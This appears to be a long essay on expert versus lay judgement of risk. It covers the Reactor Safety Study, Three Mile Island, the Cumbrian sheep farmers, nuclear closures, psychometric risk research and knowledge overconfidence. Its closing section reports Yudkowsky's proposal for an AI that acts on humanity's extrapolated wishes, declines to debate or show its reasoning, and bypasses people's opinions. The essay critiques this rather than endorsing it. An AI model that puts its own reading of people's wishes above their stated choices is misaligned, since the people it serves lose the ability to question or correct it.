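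Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. They expected most melts to kill nobody outside the plant, because deaths there also required a large release from a failed containment building, in bad weather and with many people downwind. They estimated the harm from 140,000 combinations of release, weather and population.

The executive summary put the chance that an accident at any of 100 reactors would kill an average American in a given year at one in five billion, against one in 4,000 for motor vehicles. It estimated that a reactor accident killing a thousand people was as likely as a meteor doing the same in an American city, about once in a million years.

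These comparisons counted only people who would die soon after an accident. Rasmussen's team mentioned this in a footnote and gave the cancer figures several pages later. For an accident with a one in a million chance per reactor per year, they predicted 170 fatal cancers a year, mostly over the following few decades. At that rate, about 5,000 people would die over thirty years, but the charts comparing nuclear power with hurricanes and plane crashes included none of these deaths. To their credit, the team wrote that "a broader segment of society" should decide what level of risk was acceptable.

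### What the Lewis review found

The physicist Harold Lewis chaired a review group that the NRC set up in 1977 after complaints from Congress. Its seven members included past critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the basic method sound and an important advance. They could not tell whether the estimate for a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that its margin of error was too narrow. The data were thin, some of the statistical methods were wrong, and the study team had not dealt adequately with common cause failures. On the other hand, the team had given little credit to operators' ability to improvise in an emergency.

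Some of the mistakes were simple. Rasmussen's team had written that strontium leaking into a small river after an accident would stay well below the permitted level. Lewis and colleagues used the study's own numbers and found that it would reach ten times that level. The team had also defended their method with a chart of 50 successful predictions, without mentioning that the predictions were about simple devices such as meters and switches.

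In their review, Lewis and colleagues were most critical of the executive summary, by far the most widely read part of the study. They found that it had been written for the public in a "generally soothing tone", with too little about uncertainty or delayed deaths. Outside reviewers had repeatedly asked the team to label the deaths in the charts as early deaths, but the team had not done so. According to an NRC history, some officials had wanted the study to prove that reactors were safe.

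Some people on the technical side showed contempt, and Lewis and colleagues shared a little of it. They complained that a peer comment on reactor safety had come to mean "anything written by anybody to anybody asserting anything about anything". But they also criticised NRC staff for a "siege mentality" that kept them from distinguishing good criticism from bad. A regulator that expects its critics to be ignorant may miss the ones who are right.

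On 18 January 1979 the NRC's chairman sent Congress a statement withdrawing the commission's endorsement of the study's summary (Hendrie, 1979). The commission no longer regarded the study's figure for the overall risk of an accident as reliable, although in 1975 it had called the study "a soundly based and impressive work".

The electricity industry's research institute had also reviewed the study. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study had most likely overstated the risk by a factor of 12, though it too found the error bars far too narrow. The experts agreed that Rasmussen's team had been overconfident, but disagreed about the direction of the error in its estimate.

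### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks after Hendrie's statement, on 28 March 1979, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the accident began when the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut down automatically. A valve opened to relieve the pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape as steam, but the control room instruments indicated that the valve had closed. The operators had no gauge for the water level over the core, and other readings suggested that the system was getting too full, so they cut back the emergency cooling water and the core overheated.

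Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and operator error as important sources of risk. Six months before the Three Mile Island accident, Lewis and colleagues warned that the NRC was paying too little attention to this finding in its research and regulation. The NRC had publicised the team's reassuring estimate of total risk but neglected the finding that could have helped. It changed its approach after the accident. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history, concludes that the accident restored the credibility of Rasmussen's report, and American regulators now use the report's method widely.

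How surprising was the accident if the published rate was right? Lewis and colleagues counted some 300 reactor-years of commercial experience in 1978. About 70 reactors were running by then, so the total had reached roughly 340 by the following March. At one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one melt was:

1 − (1 − 1/20,000)³⁴⁰ ≈ 1.7 per cent

Had the true rate been one in 2,000, the chance would have been about 16 per cent. The accident was therefore roughly nine times as likely at the higher rate, which is a good reason to revise the estimate towards it. But a single accident leaves the rate uncertain. By the usual 95 per cent standard, one melt in 340 reactor-years is compatible with rates from about one in 60 to one in 13,000. The published figure falls just outside that range, but the summary allowed for an error of a factor of five in its probabilities, and five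 times the published rate, or one in 4,000, is well inside it.

The definition of a core melt also matters. Rasmussen's team assumed that a melting core would eventually breach the containment building, but at Three Mile Island the melting stopped before that. American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another melt. The published rate gives a 22 per cent chance of at least one melt in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, so a single melt is unremarkable. But that record can't show that the 1975 estimate was right, because the operators improved the plants and their training after the accident.

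Lewis's worry about common causes proved well founded. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, one tsunami disabled the backup power for several reactors, and three cores melted.

In *TMI Lessons*, Devanney, a supporter of nuclear power, argues that the industry misled people by quoting a tiny frequency and letting them hear "no need to worry", when with enough reactors another release is certain sooner or later. The 1975 figures support his argument. If each reactor has a one in 20,000 chance of a core melt per year, a hundred reactors running for forty years have an 18 per cent chance of at least one, which is higher than the comparison with meteors would have led people to expect.

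The radiation did very little harm. About two million people nearby received an average dose of one millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. If cancer risk is proportional to dose, as regulators usually assume, that would cause about one death among them. People who feared that the accident had poisoned the region were wrong, and the outcome fit the study's prediction that most core melts would kill few or no people.

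Two days after the Three Mile Island accident, the governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, and many other families decided to go too. Over the weekend, NRC experts feared that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode, though there was too little oxygen inside for that to happen. *Panic at Three Mile Island*, on the engineering history site ETHW, describes more than 100,000 "panic-stricken" residents fleeing. That description is unfair, because people who drove to their relatives for a few days were responding sensibly to officials who were frightened themselves.

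### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

After the reactor explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986, rain washed radioactive caesium onto the hills of Cumbria in north-west England. British officials at first said the caesium would have no significant effect. In June they banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, but expected the ban to last only three weeks because they thought the sheep would have got rid of much of the caesium by then. Three weeks later they extended the ban indefinitely.

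The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and published his best-known account, "Misunderstood Misunderstanding", in 1992. The scientists had relied on studies of lowland clay soils, which bind caesium and keep plants from absorbing it. In the acid, peaty soil of the hills, caesium stays available to plants, so the sheep kept eating it. The scientists had presented their forecast with great confidence without checking the hill soil.

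The farmers had not known the chemistry of caesium either, but they knew how hill farming worked. Officials advised them to keep the sheep on the cleaner grass in the valleys, but the farmers needed that grass for the winter and it could not feed so many animals. Officials also suggested feeding the sheep straw, which farmers said hill sheep would not eat. When scientists fenced sheep into plots to test a mineral that might bind the caesium, the farmers warned that animals used to roaming would lose condition in pens. The scientists later abandoned the experiment for that reason.

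Many farmers also suspected that some of the caesium came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, which had a serious fire in 1957. Scientists assured them that it came from Chernobyl, but later conceded that about half of it was older, from weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers were partly right, and they had good reason to be suspicious, since the authorities had kept details of the fire secret for decades.

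Britain lifted the last restrictions in June 2012, 26 years after imposing a ban that was supposed to last three weeks. By then they covered 327 farms in North Wales and eight in Cumbria.

Wynne's study is good evidence against the deficit model, since teaching the farmers more physics would not have corrected the forecast or made the advice workable. It does not show that lay people judge radiation risk better than scientists. The farmers had spent their lives watching sheep on those hills, which gave them the clear feedback that Schumpeter thought good judgement needed, whereas people living near a reactor have no such experience of core melts.

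### The cost of avoiding nuclear power

The argument that the public fears nuclear power too much rests mainly on a comparison with coal. Using a study of European power stations by the economist Anil Markandya and the epidemiologist Paul Wilkinson, Our World in Data estimates that coal causes about 24.6 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution. Its figure for nuclear power is 0.03, including deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. A one-gigawatt station produces nearly eight terawatt-hours in a good year, so on these figures a coal station of that size kills about 190 people a year and a nuclear one kills about one person every four years.

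Nuclear power's death rate depends on how many people Chernobyl will eventually kill, and estimates run from about 4,000 to 60,000. The world's reactors have produced roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours, so even 60,000 deaths would add only 0.6 per terawatt-hour, and coal would still be about forty times deadlier. These death rates leave out evacuated towns and ruined farmland, which people may reasonably care about, as well as climate change, which makes coal look worse.

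Germany closed eight reactors within months of Fukushima and the last three in April 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha compared electricity generation after 2011 with what it would probably have been if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. In a 2019 working paper, they estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution and a total cost of $12 billion a year. In the version published in 2022, they put the cost lower, at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths.

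At the first of those estimates, the closures would have saved lives overall only if they prevented an accident killing 10,000 people about every nine years. Nobody has produced a credible estimate of German reactor risk anywhere near that high. The figure of 1,100 deaths comes from a model, not a count of death certificates, and it depends on coal replacing the nuclear power. Germany would have avoided most of those deaths if it had closed its coal plants before its reactors.

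Japan shut down nearly all its reactors after Fukushima, which did harm partly by raising electricity prices. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that the higher prices led people to heat their homes less, and that the cold caused at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014. Japanese authorities have attributed one death to radiation from the accident, though more than 2,000 people died from the strain of the evacuation and the years of displacement.

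### Whose errors they were

The experts were right about the average danger of nuclear power, and much of the public was wrong. People feared reactors more than coal plants, though coal plants killed far more people. This is the best evidence from nuclear power for the comparison premise, and Germany's coal deaths support the harm premise.

The experts overestimated how much they knew. Rasmussen's team claimed too much precision, and British scientists applied lowland data to hills. Outsiders caught some of these errors. Critics of Rasmussen's 1975 study pointed out missing cancer deaths and weak statistics years before the NRC admitted the problem, although many of those critics were scientists, not lay people. A small group with sole control would have had less reason to listen to them.

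Experts also share the blame for the public's largest error. The summary of the Reactor Safety Study compared the risks of reactors with those of meteors, hurricanes and car crashes, but not with those of coal plants, which a country would build instead. People choosing between a reactor and a coal plant needed that comparison far more than the others. In 1978, Lewis and colleagues recommended that the government assess the risks of other ways to generate electricity.

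Angela Merkel, the chancellor who ordered the German closures, had a doctorate in quantum chemistry and had extended the reactors' lives only months before Fukushima. Most Germans supported her in 2011, but this was not an ignorant public forcing the closures on an informed elite. When the last reactors closed in April 2023, after a year of high energy prices, 59 per cent of respondents to a poll for the broadcaster ARD said closing them was wrong, and 34 per cent said it was right.

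## Experiments comparing experts and lay people on risk

In the mid-1970s, Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff, psychologists at a small research firm called Decision Research in Eugene, Oregon, began testing how well people judge everyday dangers. Some people still cite their experiments to show that the public misjudges risk, while others cite them to show that experts and lay people mean different things by "risk". Their best-known comparison of the two groups included only 15 experts.

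### Judging causes of death

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues showed 106 pairs of causes of death to 111 students and 77 members of the local League of Women Voters, a civic group whose members were among the best-informed people in town. For each pair, participants chose the cause more likely to kill a randomly picked American in the next year and estimated how many times more likely it was.

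The students chose correctly 71 per cent of the time and the League members 77 per cent. Most people could tell which cause was more common if it killed at least twice as many people as the other, but they made some bad mistakes. Strokes killed 85 per cent more Americans than all accidents, yet only about a fifth of each group chose strokes, and the students on average thought accidents were 25 times as common. Asthma killed about 20 times as many people as tornadoes, but most students chose tornadoes. The typical student's ratios were wrong by a factor of 22.5 and the typical League member's by 17.6, so being well informed about public affairs didn't help much.

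When Lichtenstein and colleagues asked other students to estimate the number of deaths from each cause directly, the students overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They also seemed to overestimate dramatic causes, such as homicide, and underestimate undramatic ones, such as diabetes. The researchers attributed this to the availability heuristic, which is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Warning people about these biases did not help them avoid the errors.

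Newspapers seemed a likely source of the examples. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) described a count of deaths reported in two American papers every other month for a year. The papers reported 486 deaths from homicide and one from diabetes, although diabetes killed twice as many Americans as homicide. People's estimates followed the newspaper coverage closely, even after the researchers allowed for the true death rates, but Slovic and colleagues noted that public concern might also influence what newspapers print.

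The newspaper explanation has held up less well than the rest. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) reanalyzed the 1978 data together with data from later replications. In every dataset, the media greatly overreported dramatic deaths. But only the people in the original study reliably overestimated dramatic causes compared with undramatic ones, and the combined data gave evidence against this bias. People seemed to rely more on deaths among those they knew than on the news. The public does make large errors about death rates, but there is little support for the common claim that sensational news causes them.

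Researchers can also make people look more or less ignorant by changing the question. Fischhoff and Donald MacGregor asked one group how many of every 100,000 people who catch influenza die, and the average answer was 393. They told another group that 80 million Americans catch influenza in a normal year and asked how many die. The average answer was 4,800, or 6 in 100,000. The true rate was about 1 in 100,000, so both average answers were too high, but the first was much further off.

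### Ranking thirty hazards

In 1979 Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein published *Rating the Risks*, in which four groups ranked 30 activities and technologies from least to most risky. The lay groups were 40 League members, 30 students and 25 members of the Active Club, an organisation of business and professional people. The 15 experts all worked on risk assessment in some way, and included a geographer, a lawyer and a biochemist. These are some of the ranks, with 1 as the riskiest:

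| Hazard | League members | Students | Active Club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Mountain climbing | 15 | 22 | 12 | 29 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 17 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

The researchers found technical estimates of yearly deaths for 25 of the hazards and compared them with each group's ratings. The correlation was 0.92 for the experts, 0.62 for the League members, 0.56 for the Active Club and 0.50 for the students, where 1 would be a perfect match. Unlike the lay groups, the experts seemed to treat "risk" as another word for yearly deaths.

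Lay people did not rate nuclear power as risky because they overestimated its death toll. The researchers tested this explanation by asking them for estimates. League members and students gave nuclear power the highest risk rating of all 30 hazards but the lowest estimate of deaths in a normal year. The League members' typical estimate was about 20 deaths, well below the technical figure of 100.

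The lay respondents were thinking of a disastrous year. Asked how many more people would die in such a year, almost 40 per cent gave answers that implied more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power, and more than a quarter gave answers that implied at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 early deaths, a figure that left out later cancers. Given those cancers and the estimates for Chernobyl, 10,000 deaths now looks high for a single year but not absurd, while 100,000 still looks far too high.

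Also, not all the figures the researchers used to check these answers were recorded counts. They had good counts for handguns and commercial flights, but the figure for nuclear power came from experts' calculations. An expert who had read those calculations would give a matching answer even if the calculations were wrong.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

To find out what else went into the lay ratings, the researchers had each group score the hazards on nine characteristics, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it and whether it can kill many people at once. This approach became known as the psychometric paradigm. Many of the characteristics were correlated. For example, hazards that people chose also tended to be familiar and controllable. The researchers used factor analysis, which finds a few dimensions behind many related scores, to reduce the nine to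 two. In later versions, one is usually called dread and covers risks that seem catastrophic, fatal and out of control. The other is unfamiliarity and covers risks that are new, delayed or poorly understood.

Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of all nine characteristics, while X-rays, which also expose people to radiation, did not. The researchers could predict the League members' and students' risk ratings almost perfectly from the lay groups' scores for dread and lethality and their estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years. The experts' ratings had no relation to any of the nine characteristics.

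Two people can therefore agree on the facts and still rank risks differently. Suppose a mountain road kills 12 people every year. A dam above a town of 2,000 has a one in a hundred chance each year of bursting and killing 1,000 people, an average of 10 deaths a year. Anna and Ben accept these figures. Anna ranks the road as the greater risk because 12 is more than 10. Ben thinks that losing half the town at once would also destroy its school, its businesses and most of its families, so he counts each death from the dam as one and a half. This gives the dam a score of 15, and he ranks it first even though he knows it has about a 60 per cent chance of killing nobody in the next fifty years.

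No measurement could show that either of them is wrong. But if Ben ranked the dam first because he believed it had a one in ten chance of bursting each year, he would be wrong, and an engineer could correct him. The rankings alone don't show whether a disagreement is about values or facts. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in a 2002 review of Slovic's work that when lay people disagree with experts, it is often because they have the facts wrong, and that crediting them with richer values can flatter them. Both sides are partly right about nuclear power, since the lay groups cared more about catastrophe than the experts did, and many of them also expected an implausibly large one.

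Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated an early version of the study with a new American sample and found broadly the same two dimensions nearly forty years later. But the near-perfect predictions apply to group averages, and averaging removes most of the differences between people. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg found that dread, unfamiliarity and similar characteristics explain only about a fifth of the variation between individuals. He also found that much the same things shaped nuclear waste experts' perception of risk as shaped the public's, and he called the idea that experts think only about death rates an urban legend.

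### Rowe and Wright's review of nine studies

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, examined all nine studies that had compared the two groups. They found little evidence that experts judge risks differently from the public or more accurately, although researchers had generally accepted both claims by the 1990s.

Most of the nine studies did report large differences between experts and lay people. Toxicologists, nuclear scientists, aquatic scientists and computer experts generally saw less risk in their own fields than lay people did. But Slovic's 15 experts rated 26 of the 30 hazards as riskier than any of the lay groups did. Experts and lay people largely agreed in two studies. Safety managers in North Sea oil and gas production saw their industry's hazards much as the public did, and undergraduates rated the political risk of various countries much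 as professional analysts did.

Rowe and Wright thought that many of the differences between experts and lay people might have nothing to do with expertise. None of the studies had matched the two groups by age, sex, education and social background, and several hardly described their participants. A Dutch survey about the millennium bug, published a year after the review, also compared unmatched groups. Men made up 93 per cent of its computer experts and 63 per cent of its lay sample, and 88 per cent of the experts were highly educated, compared with 41 per cent of the lay sample.

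Melissa Finucane and colleagues, in *Gender, race, and perceived risk* (2000), followed up an earlier finding that American men judged risks lower than women did, and white people judged them lower than people of colour did. These differences arose mainly because about 30 per cent of white men judged risks to be extremely low. Finucane and colleagues favoured a social and political explanation over a biological one. Other researchers found a similar gap between male and female scientists, despite their scientific training. A panel of experts made up mostly of white men may therefore be less worried than the public for reasons unrelated to what its members know.

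Experts are sometimes more worried than the public. In a 2007 American survey, more than 30 per cent of nanotechnology scientists worried that the technology might harm human health, compared with about 20 per cent of the public.

The evidence that experts are more accurate was thinner still. Only Slovic's study had checked anybody's judgements against death rates. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, listed its weaknesses in a later review:

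- There were only 15 experts.
- Nobody could be an expert on everything from mountain climbing to spray cans.
- The lay groups may not have realised that researchers would mark their answers against death rates. They were asked about "risk", and answered a broader question.

These are good reasons to distrust the gap between 0.92 and the lay groups' scores, but not to think that it is zero. Rowe and Wright found that almost nobody had tested whether experts judge risk better, which is different from finding that they don't.

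### Underwriters and helicopter pilots

A fair test needs experts who work with the risks being judged and a plain question about frequency. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments*, gave life insurance underwriters and university students a list of potentially lethal events. Underwriters decide whether to insure people and at what price, so estimating how likely people are to die is close to their job. Both groups estimated how likely people are to die of each condition, and how likely they are to die of it if they already have it. The chief underwriter said the second question captured the essence of his daily work.

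The experts had a small advantage, and only on some of the measures:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Estimating the chance of death directly | Students did as well as underwriters |
| Choosing the deadlier of two conditions | Underwriters slightly ahead, but not by a statistically significant margin |
| Saying how many times deadlier it is | Underwriters significantly better |

Both groups put the conditions in roughly the right order, but both overestimated the chance of death for nearly every condition and underestimated how much deadlier some were than others. More than twenty years earlier, the students in Eugene had also underestimated large ratios.

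Wright and colleagues attributed the underwriters' small advantage to how they learn. A firm judges junior underwriters by whether they agree with senior ones, and a customer they should have turned down may not die until twenty years into the policy. They can therefore become very good at matching senior underwriters' judgments without getting much better at predicting deaths.

*Aviation Risk Perception* (Thomson, Önkal and colleagues, 2004) tested people who get better feedback. It compared 36 experienced Turkish military helicopter pilots, who had flown an average of 2,412 hours, with 28 trainees, who averaged 55. All were men from the same military academy and aviation school, so most of Rowe and Wright's objections about background did not apply. Each man rated the riskiness of 13 kinds of incident, such as a bird strike or a hydraulic failure.

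The pilots' ratings had an average correlation of 0.29 with how often the incidents had happened, compared with −0.04 for the trainees' ratings, which was no better than chance. The pilots did best at recognising which dangers were rare. They rated bird strikes, lightning strikes and electrical failures as less risky than the trainees did, and none of the three appeared in the accident figures. Thomson and colleagues suspected that the trainees' courses had spent as much time on unlikely accidents as on common ones.

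A correlation of 0.29 is still low, partly because the pilots, like the lay people in Eugene, did not take "risk" to mean frequency alone. If two incidents were equally common, the pilots rated the one more likely to kill someone as riskier. The study also compared experts with trainees, so it provides little evidence about the general public.

The pilots' experience may also have had a drawback. Thomson and colleagues described five situations, such as overloading a helicopter at dusk to rescue four injured people, and asked each man what he would do. Those who had flown more hours were more likely to choose the risky option. The researchers thought this might be overconfidence, though a pilot with 2,000 hours may be right to think he can manage a landing that a trainee should not try.

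### When expertise helps

Weather forecasting is the clearest success. When American forecasters predict a 70 per cent chance of rain, it rains on about 70 per cent of those days. This match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen is called calibration. Forecasters make a prediction every day and learn the next day whether it was right, and their predictions don't affect the weather. Researchers have also found good calibration among expert bridge players and forecasters of interest rates, but poor calibration among clinical psychologists.

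In a 1994 review, Fergus Bolger and George Wright counted six studies in which experts judged well and nine in which they judged poorly. They proposed that experts judge well if the task is one they do at work and the work lets them learn from their results. If either condition is missing, a professional title and long experience may improve their judgment very little.

Frequent feedback doesn't always improve judgment. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, but in one study they were no better than lay people at judging how often particular hands come up, probably because they had no reason to pay attention. Feedback can also be misleading. The psychologist Hillel Einhorn gave the example of a busy waiter who guesses which customers will tip badly and gives them poor service. When they tip badly, he concludes that he is a good judge of customers. Similarly, a safety official who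 shuts down every plant he distrusts never finds out which of them would have been safe.

Rare disasters are the hardest case, although Thomson and colleagues argue that investigating each accident in detail can partly make up for the small number. New dangers have no past accidents to investigate. Experts on mad cow disease first underestimated the risk to people and then, at the upper end of their range, greatly overestimated it. In 1989 a British scientific committee called the risk remote. People began to die of the human form in the mid-1990s, and by 2000 some scientists' highest estimates of the eventual toll were above 100,000, but Britain has recorded 178 deaths.

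These results support Schumpeter's view that good judgement depends on clear feedback. Experts may still know more than other people about how an unprecedented catastrophe could happen, but the experiments give no reason to trust experts' precise estimates of the risk.

### Overconfidence in lay people and experts

Poor judgement does less harm when people know its limits, but neither experts nor lay people do. Slovic and colleagues asked people to choose the more common of two causes of death and to give the odds that they were right. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73 per cent of the time. When they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were wrong one time in ten. About 30 per cent of them gave odds above 50 to 1 that homicide was more common than suicide, when suicide was more common.

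Experts can do just as badly. In one study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay under it gave way. Each gave a range that he thought had a 50 per cent chance of containing the answer, and none of the seven did. If the engineers had judged their own uncertainty correctly and independently, the chance of that would have been 1 in 128.

Another experiment tested whether people notice what a diagram leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of the reasons a car might not start and asked what share of failures each branch caused. Some people saw a version without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief such as vandalism. They should have moved those failures into the category "all other problems", raising it from about 8 per cent to 47 per cent, but they raised it to only 14 per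 cent. Professional mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience should have raised it from 6 per cent to 44 per cent, but raised it to 22 per cent.

The mechanics made about 40 per cent of the correction they needed and the lay people about 16 per cent, so it seems a little harsh that Slovic and colleagues called the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people to what was missing from the diagram. Still, cars fail to start every day, and mechanics spend their careers finding out why. If they overlook half of what is missing, engineers who draw a diagram for a new kind of reactor will probably overlook something too.

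Slovic and colleagues did not think their findings justified taking decisions away from the public. They thought many lay errors came from biased information, which education might correct, and some public fears sensibly reflected the fact that experts disagree and have been wrong before. They also argued that managing hazards depends on people obeying safety rules, accepting substitutes and voting sensibly, so experts could not do it alone even if they judged risk much better. Giving experts "an exclusive franchise" would gain short-term efficiency but sacrifice an informed citizenry. The argument about public cooperation is stronger for seat belts than for reactors, which a few hundred trained people can run on their own.

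### Opponents who know least and feel surest

The strongest evidence against the public's judgment of risk is about people who reject what most scientists believe. In 2019 Philip Fernbach, Nicholas Light and colleagues asked people in the United States, France and Germany how strongly they opposed genetically modified food and how well they thought they understood it, then gave them a true-or-false science quiz. The strongest opponents scored lowest on the quiz and rated their understanding highest.

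Light, Fernbach and colleagues extended this to seven issues, including vaccination, homeopathy and nuclear power, in *Knowledge overconfidence is associated with anti-consensus views on controversial scientific issues* (2022), and found the same general pattern. In one study, people could bet money on their own knowledge of an issue. Stronger opponents of the scientific consensus were more willing to bet, and they earned less. The researchers found similar overconfidence among people who refused COVID-19 vaccines.

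In a separate American survey, Matthew Motta, Timothy Callaghan and Steven Sylvester found that about a third of adults thought they knew at least as much as doctors and scientists about the causes of autism. Among those who did worst on a test of the subject, 62 per cent thought so.

These findings support the ignorance premise and add a worse problem, overconfidence. People who know little about a question but are sure they understand it have no reason to listen to an expert or leave the question alone, as they might if they recognized their ignorance. If they are also the most active in a debate, public participation could give the least informed people the most influence.

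But the studies describe the strongest opponents, not the public as a whole. The quizzes tested mostly textbook science, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, so the scores are weak evidence of whether a person understands how a regulator works or knows whether to trust it. The Cumbrian sheep farmers might have failed the quiz and still been right about their hills. "Consensus" also fits some issues better than others. Nearly all biologists accept evolution, but in a survey the Pew Research Center published in 2015, 65 per cent of American scientists favoured building more nuclear power stations, compared with 45 per cent of the public. That is a clear majority but not a consensus, and the question is partly one of values, so opposing new reactors is not the same kind of mistake as thinking vaccines cause autism.

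### Science literacy and disagreement

If ignorance caused these disputes, people who knew more science would disagree less. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this in 2012 with 1,540 American adults. They measured each person's knowledge of basic science and skill with numbers, and asked how serious a risk climate change posed. They also separated people who favoured traditional authority and leaving individuals to look after themselves from those who favoured equality and collective responsibility.

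Across the whole sample, people who knew more science were very slightly less worried about climate change, but the pattern differed by outlook. People with the egalitarian outlook worried a little more the more science they knew, while people with the traditional outlook worried less, which put them further from what climate scientists believe. The two groups disagreed most among their most scientifically literate members. On nuclear power, people of both outlooks worried less the more science they knew, but the gap between them still widened.

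Kahan's explanation is that holding the wrong view about the climate does an individual no harm, because one person's opinion doesn't affect the climate, while disagreeing with friends and neighbours can do them a good deal of harm. People therefore use their abilities to defend their own side's position, and more able people do this better. The survey can't prove this, because well-informed people may simply have read more of the sources they already trusted, and each side trusts different ones.

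Either explanation counts against the deficit model. The finding also counts against proposals to give more power to citizens who pass a science test, since they would be more divided on climate change than the citizens they replaced. It is a much weaker objection to relying on climate scientists, who overwhelmingly agree that people are warming the planet, because Kahan tested the effect of knowing some science, not of spending a career studying the climate.

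Using American survey data, Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff found in 2017 that better-educated people were more divided along political or religious lines over stem cell research, the Big Bang, evolution and climate change. They found little sign of this for nanotechnology and genetically modified food, which had not become party issues. More knowledge may therefore do the most to bring people's views together before they learn which position their political or religious group holds.

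## What early AI safety writers said about the public

A few people began writing regularly about the dangers of superintelligent AI in the early 2000s, when hardly anyone had heard of the idea and no political party had a position on it. Much of the writing came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, and from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which he co-founded in 2000 and which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The institute was tiny, and its staff told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that it spent about $500,000 a year. Many of the arguments took place on LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky started in 2009.

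These writers often said most people did not understand the danger, but they said the same about professors, politicians and most AI researchers. Several of their reasons for leaving the public out concerned time, money and rivals more than the public's ignorance.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an AI powerful enough to reshape the world should work out what humanity would want under better conditions and act on that. He rejected both giving the AI a list of moral rules and letting everyone vote on what it should do.

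Yudkowsky explained the idea with the example of a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred chooses box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky called box B Fred's "volition", because Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. The AI would make the same kind of correction for everybody. It would model people's minds and predict "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", had grown up further together and were closer to the people we would like to be. If Fred wanted to kill a man out of hatred but believed that hatred never justifies killing, the AI would not count the murder as part of his volition.

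The AI would act only where these predicted wishes agreed. It would consider how strongly and clearly people held a wish as well as how many held it, so a preference that 60 per cent of people held weakly could lose to one that 10 per cent held strongly. Preventing something would take less agreement than making it happen. The AI would also rely less on a prediction if the prediction was uncertain, if the person's wishes contradicted each other, or if the person would find the result hard to understand today. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to predict, the AI was supposed to fail visibly and safely.

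Yudkowsky assumed that everyone was ignorant, including the people building the AI. He called the programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no larger vote than anyone else, and he said that if he wrote a list of ten inalienable rights himself, he would get at least three wrong. He asked what advice he would give al-Qaeda programmers who were building such an AI and sincerely feared making a mistake. He would not want them to write their religion into it, so he concluded that he should not write in his own morality.

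Yudkowsky's proposal would take everyone's values into account and forbid the programmers to steer the result once the process was running, but nobody would ask the public whether to start it. The programmers would also choose the method of prediction, and Yudkowsky admitted that handing the decision to humanity "is still a decision". He considered letting a "Last Judge" look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no, but the programmers would appoint the judge. He expected the AI to give way to direct voting "when people are grown enough to handle it", but until then he thought "direct voting is a bad idea" because people's decisions do not match their volitions.

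Yudkowsky also thought the AI should not debate with humanity or even show its reasoning, because people ought to invent their own philosophies. Someone who disliked what it did would therefore have had no way to find out whether it had corrected their mistake or misunderstood them.

Yudkowsky knew that this kind of reasoning is dangerous between people. He wrote that if a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people are bad at predicting each other and like to meddle in other people's lives for those people's own good. He thought different precautions applied to an AI, which might predict far better and need not share the urge to meddle. That may be true of the AI, but its builders would still be human, and everyone else would have to take their word for how it worked. Coherent extrapolated volition respects people's values more than most forms of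 guardianship do, but it bypasses their opinions, and it depends on the trust premise when the builders switch it on.

### Local and majoritarian strategies

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) divided strategies for reducing risk into three kinds, according to how many people have to cooperate. A local strategy needs one group with enough money and talent for a particular task. A majoritarian strategy needs the cooperation of most members of a large group, such as a country's voters or the world's governments. A unanimous strategy fails if even one small group refuses to take part.

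Yudkowsky preferred a local strategy, in which one team would build a safe AI before anyone built a dangerous one. He argued that a political movement takes decades and the whole working lives of many people, and that history books make success look more likely than it is because they leave out the movements that failed. He thought raising a hundred million dollars, though hard, was vastly easier than achieving global political change.

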